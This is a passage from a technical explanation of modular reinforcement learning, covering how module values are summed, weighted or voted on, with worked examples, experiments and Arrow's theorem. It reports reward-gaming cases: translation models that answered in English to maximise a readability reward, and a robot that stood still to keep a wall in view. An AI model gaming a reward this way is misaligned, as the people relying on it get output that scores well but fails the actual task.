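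Under that last condition, FindFood and AvoidWolf in Bunny World would both have to observe the rabbit, the food and the wolf. They would then have to estimate 125,000 values between them, twice as many as a single learner. Russell and Zimdars found that modules can use much smaller state and action spaces in some cases, but this is not guaranteed in general. If FindFood cannot observe the wolf, the rabbit will sometimes head for the food and sometimes run away from it in states that look identical to the module. The module's Q-values average over both cases, in proportions that depend on where the rabbit has been going, which changes as the modules learn. Laroche and colleagues criticize Sprague and Ballard for training modules with partial views by Sarsa without addressing this threat to convergence.

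Training the modules with Sarsa also makes them harder to reuse. A FindFood module trained this way has learned how much food the rabbit will get when AvoidWolf also influences its movements. If the designer adds a Rest module, the rabbit behaves differently and FindFood's values are out of date. A Q-learning module's values don't depend on the other modules in this way. This makes the module easier to reuse, but it is also why adding its values to those of other modules gives the wrong total.

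Where the conditions hold, the separate values can also help explain an agent's decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train the parts with an off-policy variant of Q-learning, which can learn from behaviour other than the policy it evaluates. They prove that it reaches both an optimal policy and correct values for each part. Each explanation lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages. For the rabbit, grazing is better than foraging by 7 for Safety and 2 for Rest, but worse by 3 for Food, so Safety alone is a sufficient reason to graze. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues use the same kind of decomposition to help designers diagnose why an agent is failing to learn.

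### Three kinds of planning in Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compare three ways to learn a module's values, each with a different assumption about the agent's later actions. Egocentric planning assumes that the module will choose them all. Agnostic planning assumes that they will be random, so its update uses an average over all actions instead of the maximum. Empathic planning assumes that the arbitrator will choose them, as in the Sarsa remedy.

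Agnostic planning has no attractors. Each module learns values that are correct for an agent that moves at random, and it can do so without information about the other modules' rewards. These values add up correctly because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An agent that acts on the summed values is sure to do at least as well as random movement, but it may do little better. For example, it will avoid a narrow bridge because an agent moving at random would fall off.

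The test was Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through an 11 × 11 maze with 76 open positions. Each position except the starting one holds a fruit with probability one half, and two ghosts wander at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. The game ends when the player eats the last fruit or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a random one scores about −80. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many to store in a table. Laroche and colleagues gave every possible fruit its own module, which observed only the player's position, and every ghost a module that observed the player and that ghost. A game started with 39.5 active modules on average, and the largest module had 5,776 states.

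Each version trained for a million steps. Two deep networks that learned the whole game from images stopped improving at around 20 points. The egocentric modules with a discount factor of 0.9 did far worse, and barely beat a simple linear learner. Their player walked to the middle of the maze and stood there, moving only to dodge ghosts that came close, which it did perfectly. The empathic modules, with the same discount factor and sum rule, were close to the maximum score after a fifth of the training. The agnostic modules did better than the deep networks but rarely finished the fruit, because the ghost modules' values were so low, even at a distance, that they outweighed the value of the last few fruits.

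The best result came from egocentric modules with a discount factor of 0.4, which finished their games about 20 steps sooner than the others. This is consistent with the theory, because attractors hold an agent in this maze only when the discount factor is above 0.5. A player with a low discount factor goes for the nearest fruits, which is a very good strategy in Pac-Boy. Egocentric planning even suits the ghost modules. When a ghost is near, its module in effect determines the player's action, so the assumption that it will is nearly true. The first version of the paper reports that a mixture of egocentric ghost modules and empathic fruit modules did very well even at high discount factors, since modules that only repel the player do not create attractors.

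A low discount factor makes the values of distant rewards easier to lose in noise. At 0.4, a fruit five steps away adds about 0.01 to the total, and at 0.9 it adds 0.59. Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every module's reward at each step. The empathic modules with noise of standard deviation 0.1 outperformed the egocentric ones with noise of 0.01, whose values for distant fruits were too small to distinguish from the noise. The convergence theorem does not cover the empathic version in Pac-Boy, because the fruit modules can't observe the ghosts or the other fruits. That version still converged in every run they tried, but those runs all used one small game.

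Overestimated values can still be useful because they are easy to learn. In a smaller experiment, Laroche and colleagues placed five fruits on a 5 × 5 grid and trained a neural network on the correct values of 1,000 positions. The true value of a position depends on the best of 120 possible orders in which to visit the fruits, while the egocentric value depends only on the distance to each fruit. An agent with perfect knowledge does much better with the true values, but the networks trained on only 1,000 examples did better with the egocentric ones, except when the discount factor was close to 1 and attractors appeared. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also treats the sum of separately learned values as a rough approximation that takes very little computation once those values are learned and has worked well in practice. For a set of obstacles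 to avoid, it considers taking the lowest value instead of the sum, so that an action's score depends on the obstacle it is most likely to hit.

### Four needs and one body

The Pac-Boy modules had the advantage of small state spaces. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, removed that advantage to test whether separate values help by themselves. Their agent has to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a set point of 5, and each level falls a little at every step. Four resources, one for each level, are concentrated in different places on a grid, so the other levels fall while the agent restores one. The agent learns during a single life of 30,000 steps.

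One version was a single deep Q-network whose reward was the reduction in a combined measure of all four deviations. The other had four networks, each with a reward that depended on only one level. It added the networks' Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest total. All the networks received the same inputs. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it worked best for the single network.

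The single network and the modular agent differed most clearly in exploration. A deep Q-network normally starts by acting at random and becomes less random over time. The single network improved steadily as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this phase, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random phase. Their explanation is that when one module's values lead the agent to a new place, the other modules learn about that place too, so one module's exploitation serves as exploration for the rest. This benefit comes from conflict between the modules and would be smaller if their goals always led the agent in the same direction.

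They also fixed one level at 20 halfway through, far above any value in the networks' training. The single network's control of the other three levels deteriorated and did not clearly recover. The modular agent was almost unaffected, even though all four of its networks received the abnormal value as input.

The reward formula may explain part of this. The single network's reward was based on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from the set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If that term stayed in the formula as printed, correcting a deviation of 1 in another level would have given the single network a reward of about 0.002, compared with 1 if the other levels had been on target. Each module's reward was the reduction in its own squared deviation, which the fixed level could not affect. A single network trained on the sum of the four squared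 deviations would have been a fairer comparison and would have had the same goal as the modules.

Dulberg and colleagues describe the standard training method for deep Q-networks, which uses the maximum, so the modules in this study appear to have learned egocentrically. Attractors would have been mild at a discount factor of 0.5, and the study doesn't show how the modular agent would perform at 0.9.

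### Outvoted modules and dithering

Humphrys expected the sum rule to do worse than the rules based on the worst regret, and left it out of the house-robot tests. One of his objections concerns minorities. Suppose seven modules have these values:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of modules 2 to 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

The agent takes action 2. Humphrys argues that a gap as large as 10 must mean that module 1 is about to lose something permanently. If the agent could come back for the reward two steps later, action 2 would be worth γ² × 10 to module 1, or 3.6 when γ is 0.6, rather than 0. So the agent permanently gives up one goal for small gains on six others. The smallest-worst-regret rule would take action 1, which causes no module a regret of more than 2.

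Humphrys adds that the choice may be bad even if the global reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, because a module that has lost its goal can contribute nothing later. But a Q-value already includes all later rewards. If the table is accurate, the 10 and the 0 include module 1's future contributions, which should not be counted again, and action 2 is better by 2 on the agent's own measure.

The table may well be inaccurate, though. Suppose module 1's 10 is an immediate reward, while the other six modules' values are for later rewards in six different places, and the agent will have time to reach only one of them. Q-learning would still give each of the six modules its full 5 for action 2 and its full 3 for action 1, but the agent would actually earn 5 after action 2 and 10 + 3 = 13 after action 1. The majority's total of 30 counts six rewards when the agent can collect only one. The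 same error produces attractors, and values learned for the shared policy would correct it.

A similar error can occur when a module observes only part of the world. Suppose module 1's job is to stop the robot from falling down the stairs. A fall also ends the other modules' rewards, so their values for action 2 should be low, but they will be low only if those modules can observe the stairs.

Part of the objection holds even when the modules' values are accurate. The sum doesn't depend on how reward is distributed among the modules, and Humphrys points out that 100 for one module and nothing for nine others counts the same as 10 for each of the ten. A designer who wants no goal abandoned therefore has to change the rewards or use another rule.

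Humphrys also gives a case that favours the sum. Four modules each have an action worth 1 to them, and the fourth module's favourite is also worth 0.99 to the first two. That action totals 2.98, while the other three total 1 each. Each action causes some module a regret of 1, so all four tie if the agent chooses by smallest worst regret. Humphrys argues that such cases should be rare, because a state that is critical for one module will usually be ordinary for the rest. This is a guess about the agent's world that the house-robot experiment did not test.

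The other objection is that collective rules lead to dithering, in which the agent keeps switching goals and completes none. Humphrys discusses Marvin Minsky's example of an animal with food to the north and water to the south. It eats until thirst is slightly stronger than hunger, sets off south, and is starving again before it arrives. Humphrys defends W-learning by pointing to discounting. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a one-step delay loses a module 0.1 if its goal is immediately available and 0.09 if the goal is one step further away. Modules with nearer goals therefore lose more from delay, so the agent tends to finish what it has begun.

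The same gaps enter the sum, so the defence also works for the sum rule. For example, suppose a corridor has two fruits, each two steps from the agent, one to the left and one to the right. With egocentric values and a discount factor of 0.9, a step left totals 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, and standing still totals 1.62. After the step left, eating the left fruit totals 1.656 and turning back totals 1.62, so the agent eats the fruit. The agent fails to make progress only if there are three fruits in three directions, or if reaching one goal makes the other disappear.

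Pac-Boy most directly tests the charge that adding values causes paralysis. The egocentric and empathic modules used the same sum rule, the same rewards and the same discount factor of 0.9. The egocentric player stood in the middle of the maze, while the empathic player ate nearly all the fruit. Only the learned values differed, so in this game the values caused the paralysis, not the addition. When the values are correct for the whole task, the agent has no reason to drop a plan halfway unless something unexpected happens, because the rest of the best plan is still best from the next state onwards. This holds only if all the modules discount at the same rate.

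### Modules with different discount rates

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what happens when they don't. An agent can either work or play each day. Its Play module gets 0.5 for a day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. Its Work module gets 0.3 for a day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two modules' values for some possible plans gives:

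| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will face the same table, so the best plan will again be to play for one day. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

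Sarsa does not fix this. Suppose the agent plays every day and both modules learn the value of that policy. Playing today then totals 1.00, while working today and playing from then on totals 0.8 (0.3 for Work and 0.5 for Play). Playing looks better at every step, so the agent never learns that working every day would total 3. Nor is working every day stable, because one day of play always looks better, at 3.20 against 3.00.

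Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. Suppose that each module's preferences, and the agent's as well, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its modules are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then requires the agent's value to be a weighted sum of the modules' values, with the same weights in every state. Suppose also that the agent is dynamically consistent, meaning that what it prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow. Then its value must have the usual form of a reward plus a discounted future value, with some discount factor γ of its own. With two modules, whose weights are w₁ and w₂ and whose discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, the two requirements together give

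w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

If neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. Fixed weights therefore cannot combine modules with different discount factors into an agent that reliably keeps to its plans. In the example, multiplying Play's rewards by anything below 0.6 would get the agent to work, but the agent would then give up the day of play that the original values favoured.

The agent lacks a record of the past. On the first day, Play discounts a reward due on day t to 0.5ᵗ of its value, and Work discounts one to 0.9ᵗ. To keep to its first plan, the agent must therefore multiply Work's weight relative to Play's by 1.8 each day. With this adjustment, working from the second day on totals 3 × 1.8 = 5.4, while playing once more before starting work totals 0.5 + 4.86 = 5.36, so the agent starts work as planned. Pitis shows that one extra parameter for each module is enough to keep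 such a record.

The drawback is that the module with the highest discount factor gradually comes to dominate the agent's choices. After ten days Work's weight is about 357 times Play's, however important the designer considered each at the start. Pitis also proposes a compromise, historical discounting, which gives up some consistency over time to treat later interests more fairly. A designer can avoid the choice by training every module with the same discount factor, but would then have to retrain any module borrowed from another agent that used a different one.

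## How the size of value differences produces dominance and veto

In Pitis's example, Play has little influence on the action after ten days, even though Play itself has not changed. A module can lose its influence this way under any rule that adds or compares values across modules. For a weighted sum, simple algebra shows exactly when this happens.

### The conditions for getting an action and for blocking one

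Suppose the agent multiplies each module's Q-values by a weight wᵢ and takes the action with the highest total. Let a* be module i's favourite action. The agent takes a* if its total is higher than that of every other action b. Collecting module i's terms on the left and everyone else's on the right gives

wᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, a*) − Qᵢ(s, b) ] > Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ [ Qⱼ(s, b) − Qⱼ(s, a*) ]  for every other action b

The left side is module i's weighted value gap between a* and b. The right side is the other modules' combined preference for b over a*, with a negative contribution from any module that also values a* above b. If the condition holds in nearly every state, module i dominates the agent.

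Blocking an action takes less. Let a now be the action with the highest total among the other modules. Module i blocks it if

wᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, b) − Qᵢ(s, a) ] > Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ [ Qⱼ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, b) ]  for at least one action b

A module must outweigh the others on every alternative to get its favourite action, but it can block their favourite by preferring just one alternative strongly enough. If it can do only the second, it has a veto, and the others' preferences still help decide which action replaces the one it blocked.

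The rabbit shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Multiply Safety's row by a positive number c, and leave Food and Rest alone:

| | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Rest together | 13 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Safety | −c | 8c | 3c | 6c |

Food and Rest together rate foraging highest, but only 1 above grazing. Safety rates grazing 7c above foraging, so it blocks foraging when c is above 1/7. Below 1/7, the rabbit forages, as it would without Safety. Food and Rest together rate grazing 8 above fleeing, while Safety rates fleeing only 2c above grazing, so the rabbit grazes when c is between 1/7 and 4 and flees only when c is above 4.

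The veto range is wide because Safety gives one action a very low value and its two best actions similar values. If Safety gave fleeing a value of 9c and every other action 0, the rabbit would switch directly from foraging to fleeing at c = 1, with no veto range.

If one of the other rows is multiplied instead, Food controls this state when its multiplier is above 3, and Rest does when its multiplier is above 6. Neither has a veto here, because the other two modules already prefer grazing.

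These thresholds assume that the other rows stay fixed as c changes, as they do under Q-learning but not under Sarsa.

The thresholds also apply only to a single state. Humphrys describes what happens across many states in W-learning when a designer slowly raises the reward of a module that never controls the action. The module first gains control in the one or two states that are crucial to it, then in more and more, until it dominates the agent. In a finite world, a large enough multiplier will always make a module dominant under the sum rule too. The other modules then influence the action only in states where the dominant module values two or more actions equally highly and above the rest.

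### The same multiplier under other rules

Each of the rules described so far has its own tipping points as c grows:

| Rule | Forage | Graze | Flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | below 1/7 | 1/7 to 4 | above 4 |
| Smallest worst regret | tied with graze below 1/3 | 1/3 to 4 | above 4 |
| Highest Q-value | below 1.25 | never | above 1.25 |
| Negotiated W-learning | below 8/9 | never | above 8/9 |

Smallest worst regret starts to favor Safety when Safety's regret for grazing, 2c, exceeds Food's regret for fleeing, which is 8. The sum switches at the same point, but this is a coincidence of these numbers. The highest-Q-value rule starts to favor Safety when Safety's best value, 8c, exceeds Food's, which is 10. Neither this rule nor negotiated W-learning has a middle range, because neither searches for a compromise.

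None of the four rules is scale invariant. If the designer of Safety had made all its rewards ten times larger (c = 10), all four would make the rabbit flee. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten in Bunny World, a summing agent's score dropped.

### Why levels usually don't matter

Multiplying all of a module's Q-values by a constant can change which action is chosen, but adding a constant to them does not under the sum rule, W-learning or smallest worst regret. Under the sum rule, every action's total changes by the same amount. The other two rules use regrets, which are differences between a single module's Q-values, so the constant cancels out.

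A per-step bonus doesn't cancel under the highest-Q-value rule. In the earlier example, a bonus of 2 per step raised Rest's row to 8, 7, 11, 10. The rabbit would now shelter, because 11 is the largest number in the table. Grazing would still have the highest total, 23.

A rule that maximised the lowest raw value would also be sensitive to a shift, but in the opposite direction. With the original table, it would choose grazing, whose lowest value is 5. Subtracting 20 from every value in Food's row would make Food's value the lowest for every action, so the rule would choose foraging, the action with the highest Food value.

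For modules with only two possible rewards, Humphrys proves that the strength of a module in W-learning is proportional to the difference between them. Suppose a module receives r at each step on which some good event happens and s at every other step. Let G(a) be the discounted number of good steps that follow action a, with a good step n steps ahead counting as γⁿ. All steps together, good or not, count for 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The Q-value is therefore

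Q(s, a) = s/(1 − γ) + G(a)(r − s)

where the s on the right is the reward. The first term is the same for every action, so the gap between two actions a and b is (G(a) − G(b))(r − s). How much sooner or more often the good event follows one action than the other depends on the world. The designer controls only r − s.

An example from Dublin City University, where Humphrys published the proof, compares three modules that differ only in their rewards. The module with rewards of 8 and 5 is the strongest, followed by the one with 2 and 0, then the one with 10 and 9. The differences between their rewards are 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The highest-Q-value rule would instead always choose the third module's action, even though that module has the least at stake. With γ at 0.6, its Q-values lie between 22.5 and 25, compared with 12.5 to 20 for the first module and 0 to 5 for the second.

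The theorem does not extend to raising a single reward in a module that has three or more rewards. Humphrys shows in *3-reward (or more) reward functions* that this can change which action the module prefers, and that its weight may then fall. For example, a module might earn 1 per step forever after one action, but after another earn nothing for four steps, then a prize, and then 1 per step. With γ at 0.6 and a prize of 10, the first action is better by about 1.01. If the agent's leading module keeps choosing the second action, this module's weight settles at about 1.01. If the prize is 20, this module also prefers the second action, so it loses nothing from the leader's choice and its weight drops to zero.

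### Where unequal gaps come from

The most obvious reason why one module has larger gaps between its action values than another is the choice of reward units. A module's behaviour on its own does not reveal those units, sometimes even when the module has to approximate its values. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) multiplied all the rewards of a learner that approximates its values by 100, which made its gaps 100 times larger. In a separate run, they added 100 to all its values. Neither change significantly affected its performance.

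One reward can dominate even when all the rewards have a similar range. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The training method added a reward for accuracy to a reward for readability. One of the models learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. In one sample from the paper, it answered in plain English and scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model trained with rescaled rewards answered in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. All four scores lie between 0 and 1, but failing to translate raised readability by 0.59 and lowered accuracy by only 0.12.

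These models learn a policy directly instead of combining Q-values, but the arithmetic of the sum is the same. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Variation from noise counts as much as variation from real differences between outputs, so a noisy reward can outweigh a reliable one. Both MO-GRPO and *GDPO* (2026) rescale each reward before adding it to the others.

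How often rewards arrive also affects the size of the values. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth 10, while a single reward of 1 is worth at most 1. In the house robot, the module for following strangers had some of the highest weights in states where the robot had just identified a stranger. The robot could then collect a reward at every step while it kept the stranger in sight.

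Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, met the same problem when training one network to play 57 Atari games. They write that a game's effect on the network depends on the size of its rewards, how rarely they come, and how well the agent already plays. The usual precaution is to clip the rewards, which limits their size. Without clipping, the standard agent's median score fell from 59.7% of human performance to 0.3%. But clipping doesn't address the other two factors, and it also changes the goal, because if no reward is negative, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their original size.

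Because of the third item on that list, a module's gaps can change during training even if its rewards don't. Before the rabbit has found any food, the Food module has nearly equal values for all actions, so it has almost no influence on the total. If Safety keeps the rabbit away from the long grass, Food may take a long time to learn the value of going there. Poorly trained networks can also produce wrong gaps. MacGlashan and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a separate value estimate for each part of its reward. The estimate for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, which must be an error because that part of the reward is never positive.

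The discount factor changes the gaps in a less uniform way. Suppose two modules each receive a single reward of 1 for reaching a fruit. One discounts at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. A step away from the fruit has to be retraced, so it delays the reward by two steps. These are the gaps between a step towards the fruit and a step away from it:

| Steps to the fruit | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
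|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.074 |

Next to its fruit, the short-sighted module is about four times as strong as the other. Ten steps away, it is only one fiftieth as strong, so no single multiplier can make the two modules equally strong everywhere.

Such uneven gaps cause problems even for a single learner. Van Seijen and colleagues found that low discount factors worked well when a learner kept a separate value for every state, but failed below some threshold when it had to generalise between neighbouring states. Larger gaps didn't help, so they concluded that the cause was the variation in gap size between states. In a modular agent, a short-sighted module's tiny gaps in distant states also compete with the approximation errors of every other module.

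Finally, irreversible mistakes produce larger value differences than delays do, and the contrast grows with the discount factor. If a module has an expected return of 10 and never receives a negative reward, a two-step detour reduces that return by at most 1.9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.2 at 0.99. A fall down the stairs reduces it by the full 10 at either discount factor. A module that guards against irreversible harm will therefore have small gaps between its action values most of the time and very large ones near a hazard.

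### A robot that watches the wall

The robot in Humphrys's *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)* has eight modules, one of which was meant to make it follow walls. If this module has a large reward and each of the others has a reward of 0.001, its regrets are so much larger than theirs that it wins control in almost every state, and the robot leaves fires burning and dirt on the floor.

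The robot spends all its time standing still beside a wall instead of following it. The module's reward depended on having a wall in view, and standing still is the easiest way to keep one in view. Because this module dominated the others, the flaw in its reward determined the whole robot's behaviour. In the best set of strengths that Humphrys's search found, the same module had a tiny reward and never took control, so the flaw did no harm.

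### Measuring which module decides

Counting how often each module gets control can mislead as a test for dominance, because a module's goal may be met even if it never wins. In Humphrys's tuned robot, the module for returning to the charging plug had almost no strength and never won. Winning was unnecessary because the module for keeping away from walls drew the robot towards the middle of the room, and so quite often past the plug. The module for identifying people rarely won either, because the module for following strangers also sent the robot to inspect anyone unfamiliar.

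Another method is to remove a module and see whether the agent's action changes. In this state, removing Safety makes the rabbit forage instead of graze, but it still grazes if either Food or Rest is removed. At c = 10, Safety is again the only module whose removal changes the action, this time from fleeing to foraging. To tell a veto from control, the designer also has to check whether the module assigns its highest value to the chosen action.

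MacGlashan and colleagues adapted this idea to robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force applied at each joint. They define the influence of one part of the reward as the distance between the best action with it and the best action without it. Calculating this exactly would require training a new agent for every part removed, so they use a shortcut. They keep the current value estimates and compare the direction in which the total would push the action with the direction in which it would push without that part. In symbols,

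influence of part i = λ ‖ ∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a) ‖

where ∇ is the slope of the value as the action changes, Q₋ᵢ is the total without part i, and λ is a fixed step size. Dividing by the sum of all the influences gives each part's share.

Because the total is a sum, the difference between the two slopes is the weighted slope of part i. A slope is a value gap per unit of change in the action, so multiplying a part's values by ten multiplies its influence by ten, while adding a constant to them leaves its influence unchanged. A part with very high but nearly uniform values has little influence, since the agent will receive most of that value whatever it does.

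In one demonstration, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground. Its reward includes a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for falling. On one recorded walk, the bonus had more influence nearly all the time. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it reached an obstacle it could not pass and stood still to avoid falling.

The measure also showed that the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, because an untrained walker falls far more often than it moves forward. As a result, the robot tended to learn to stand still. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, the robots made significantly more progress early in training, over ten trials. The original agent also learned to walk well eventually, so dominance slowed learning in this case but did not worsen the final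 result.

In the landing task, the influence of the crash penalty started high and fell as the agent improved. Rewards for position, angle and speed, which the designers had added only as guidance, kept a large influence to the end. MacGlashan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent may rely on these rewards too much.

The shortcut can understate how much one part of the reward determines the action. Suppose an agent chooses a single number a, and two parts of its reward have the values −100(a − 1)² and −(a + 1)². The best compromise is about 0.98, close to the first part's optimum of 1. Removing the first part would move the best action by 1.98, while removing the second would move it by 0.02. But the two slopes must cancel out at the compromise, so both have a size of 3.96 and the measure gives each part a share of one half. With more parts, or an agent that has not yet reached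 the best action, the shares need not be equal, but they can still understate one part's influence.

MacGlashan and colleagues note that the value estimates describe the current policy, so they do not show what the agent would do if it were retrained with different weights.

### Higher stakes or larger units

A module may have large gaps between its action values because it has more at stake, or just because its designer used larger numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider this problem for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is a module with its own Q-values, and the agent gives each one a credence, the probability that it is correct. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", adding their values gives the second far too much weight. Ecoffet and Lehman also count it as a flaw if raising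 the stakes for one theory does not increase its influence.

Comparing gaps within a single module helps distinguish real stakes from the choice of unit. Safety's gap between grazing and foraging is 3.5 times its gap between fleeing and grazing, whatever c is and whatever constant the designer adds. Ratios between gaps in different states are also unaffected, so if Safety's gaps near a wolf are twenty times its gaps in an empty field, the unit cannot be the reason. The walking robot's fall penalty gains influence at the edge of a pit and loses it on safe ground, as a module with real stakes should. A module that has the greatest influence everywhere, like the wall-follower, is more likely to have the wrong unit.

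This evidence is not conclusive, because errors and short horizons also make gaps vary between states, and a goal may really be more important than the others at all times. Humphrys compares two versions of a module for avoiding predators, one with a reward of −10 for seeing a predator and the other with −0.1. Both propose the same actions, but the first is more likely to win. A designer might well choose the first on purpose, and the reward values alone would not distinguish that decision from a careless choice of units.

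Humphrys regards the sensitivity to scale as useful because some modules ought to be stronger than others, and multiplying a module's rewards is a simple way to strengthen it. The designer can multiply the module's old Q-values by the same number instead of retraining it. The weights in W-learning must be learned again, however, because a stronger module may take the lead in some states, where a different module may then become its main competitor. This approach assumes that one designer sets every module's strength and can observe the result.

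## Voting by modules and the limits of any voting rule

A designer who borrows modules from other people may have no good way to tune their strengths. The arbitrator can instead ignore the sizes of the Q-values and use only their order. Each module ranks the actions, and the arbitrator counts the rankings as votes. A module's ranking doesn't depend on its units, so the modules don't need to share units.

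### First choices and Borda points

Under plurality voting, each module casts one vote for the action it ranks first. In the rabbit's state, forage, flee and shelter get one vote each, so a tie-breaking rule has to choose among them. Graze gets no votes, although every module ranks it second.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With four actions, a module gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and 0 to the last:

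| Points | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The rabbit grazes, and it would still graze if Safety's rewards were ten times larger or ten times smaller. Under the sum rule, the larger rewards would make it flee and the smaller ones would make it forage. Ecoffet and Lehman, whose modules are moral theories, note that the philosopher William MacAskill recommends the Borda count for theories that rank actions without assigning them numbers.

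The price is that a vote ignores how much each module has at stake. Suppose the rabbit comes to a clearing, with the wolf lying in the grass on the far side:

| Module | Cross the clearing | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Safety | −100 | 5 |
| Rest | 3.0 | 2.9 |

With only two actions, plurality and Borda give the same result, and the rabbit crosses by two votes to one. Food and Rest gain 0.1 each and Safety loses 105. Safety's units cannot explain a loss that large, because the largest gap in Safety's original row was 9. The rabbit would still cross if the −100 were −1,000,000.

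Voting also works badly when a module has little at stake. When the wolf is far away, Safety's true values are almost equal for every action, and its learned values may differ only by estimation error. Those errors hardly affect a sum, but in a vote they determine how Safety casts a full ballot. The designer could let a module abstain when its gaps are small, but would then have to define "small" for that module, which raises the question of units again.

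The Borda count also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the rabbit finds two more thickets, both worse than the first for every module. Food values them at 3 and 2.5, Safety at 2 and 1, and Rest at 5.5 and 5.2. There are now six actions, so a first place earns 5 points. Shelter gets 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 and graze gets 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, so the rabbit goes into the original thicket. Under the sum rule, it would go on grazing. The new thickets come between shelter and graze only in Rest's ranking, which gives shelter two extra points over graze. A designer who splits one action into several similar ones can therefore change the outcome without adding any action the agent would choose.

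Developers can also end up using the Borda count without choosing it. Developers of language models often fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of responses, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this is equivalent to the Borda count if every response can have its own score. If the reward function is less flexible, it may score one response above another even when everyone preferred the second. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the method gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, since people's choices about other responses can change which of two responses gets the higher score.

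### The impossibility theorem

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that a cleverer way of counting cannot remove all these defects. They treated the modules as a society that has to make a collective choice, and applied a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Simpkins and Isbell state the result as follows. If there are three or more actions, no arbitrator can have all five of these properties:

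- Universality: it can handle any possible set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, it selects that action.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: its choice between two actions does not depend on what other actions are available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive constant does not change its choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

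Simpkins and Isbell state the third property as a condition on each module's own preferences, but Arrow's theorem requires it to hold for the arbitrator. Non-dictatorship is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. If Safety's rewards are multiplied by a large enough number, Safety dominates the rabbit's choices under the sum rule. The sum rule is still not a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, because the other modules would win if their values were larger.

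Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the arbitrator to choose between forage and graze using only the modules' values for those two actions: 10 and 7 for Food, −1 and 6 for Safety, and 3 and 5 for Rest. Suppose also that rescaling a module's values or adding a constant to them cannot change the choice. Subtracting 7 from Food's values and dividing by 3 gives 1 and 0. Adding 1 to Safety's values and dividing by 7 gives 0 and 1, as does subtracting 3 from Rest's values and dividing by 2. Any two unequal values can be reduced to 1 and 0 in this way, so the arbitrator can use only which action each module values more, and it has to compare every pair of actions by a vote.

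Majority voting is the obvious way to do that, but it can go round in circles. Suppose the modules rank three actions like this:

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | forage | graze | shelter |
| Safety | graze | shelter | forage |
| Rest | shelter | forage | graze |

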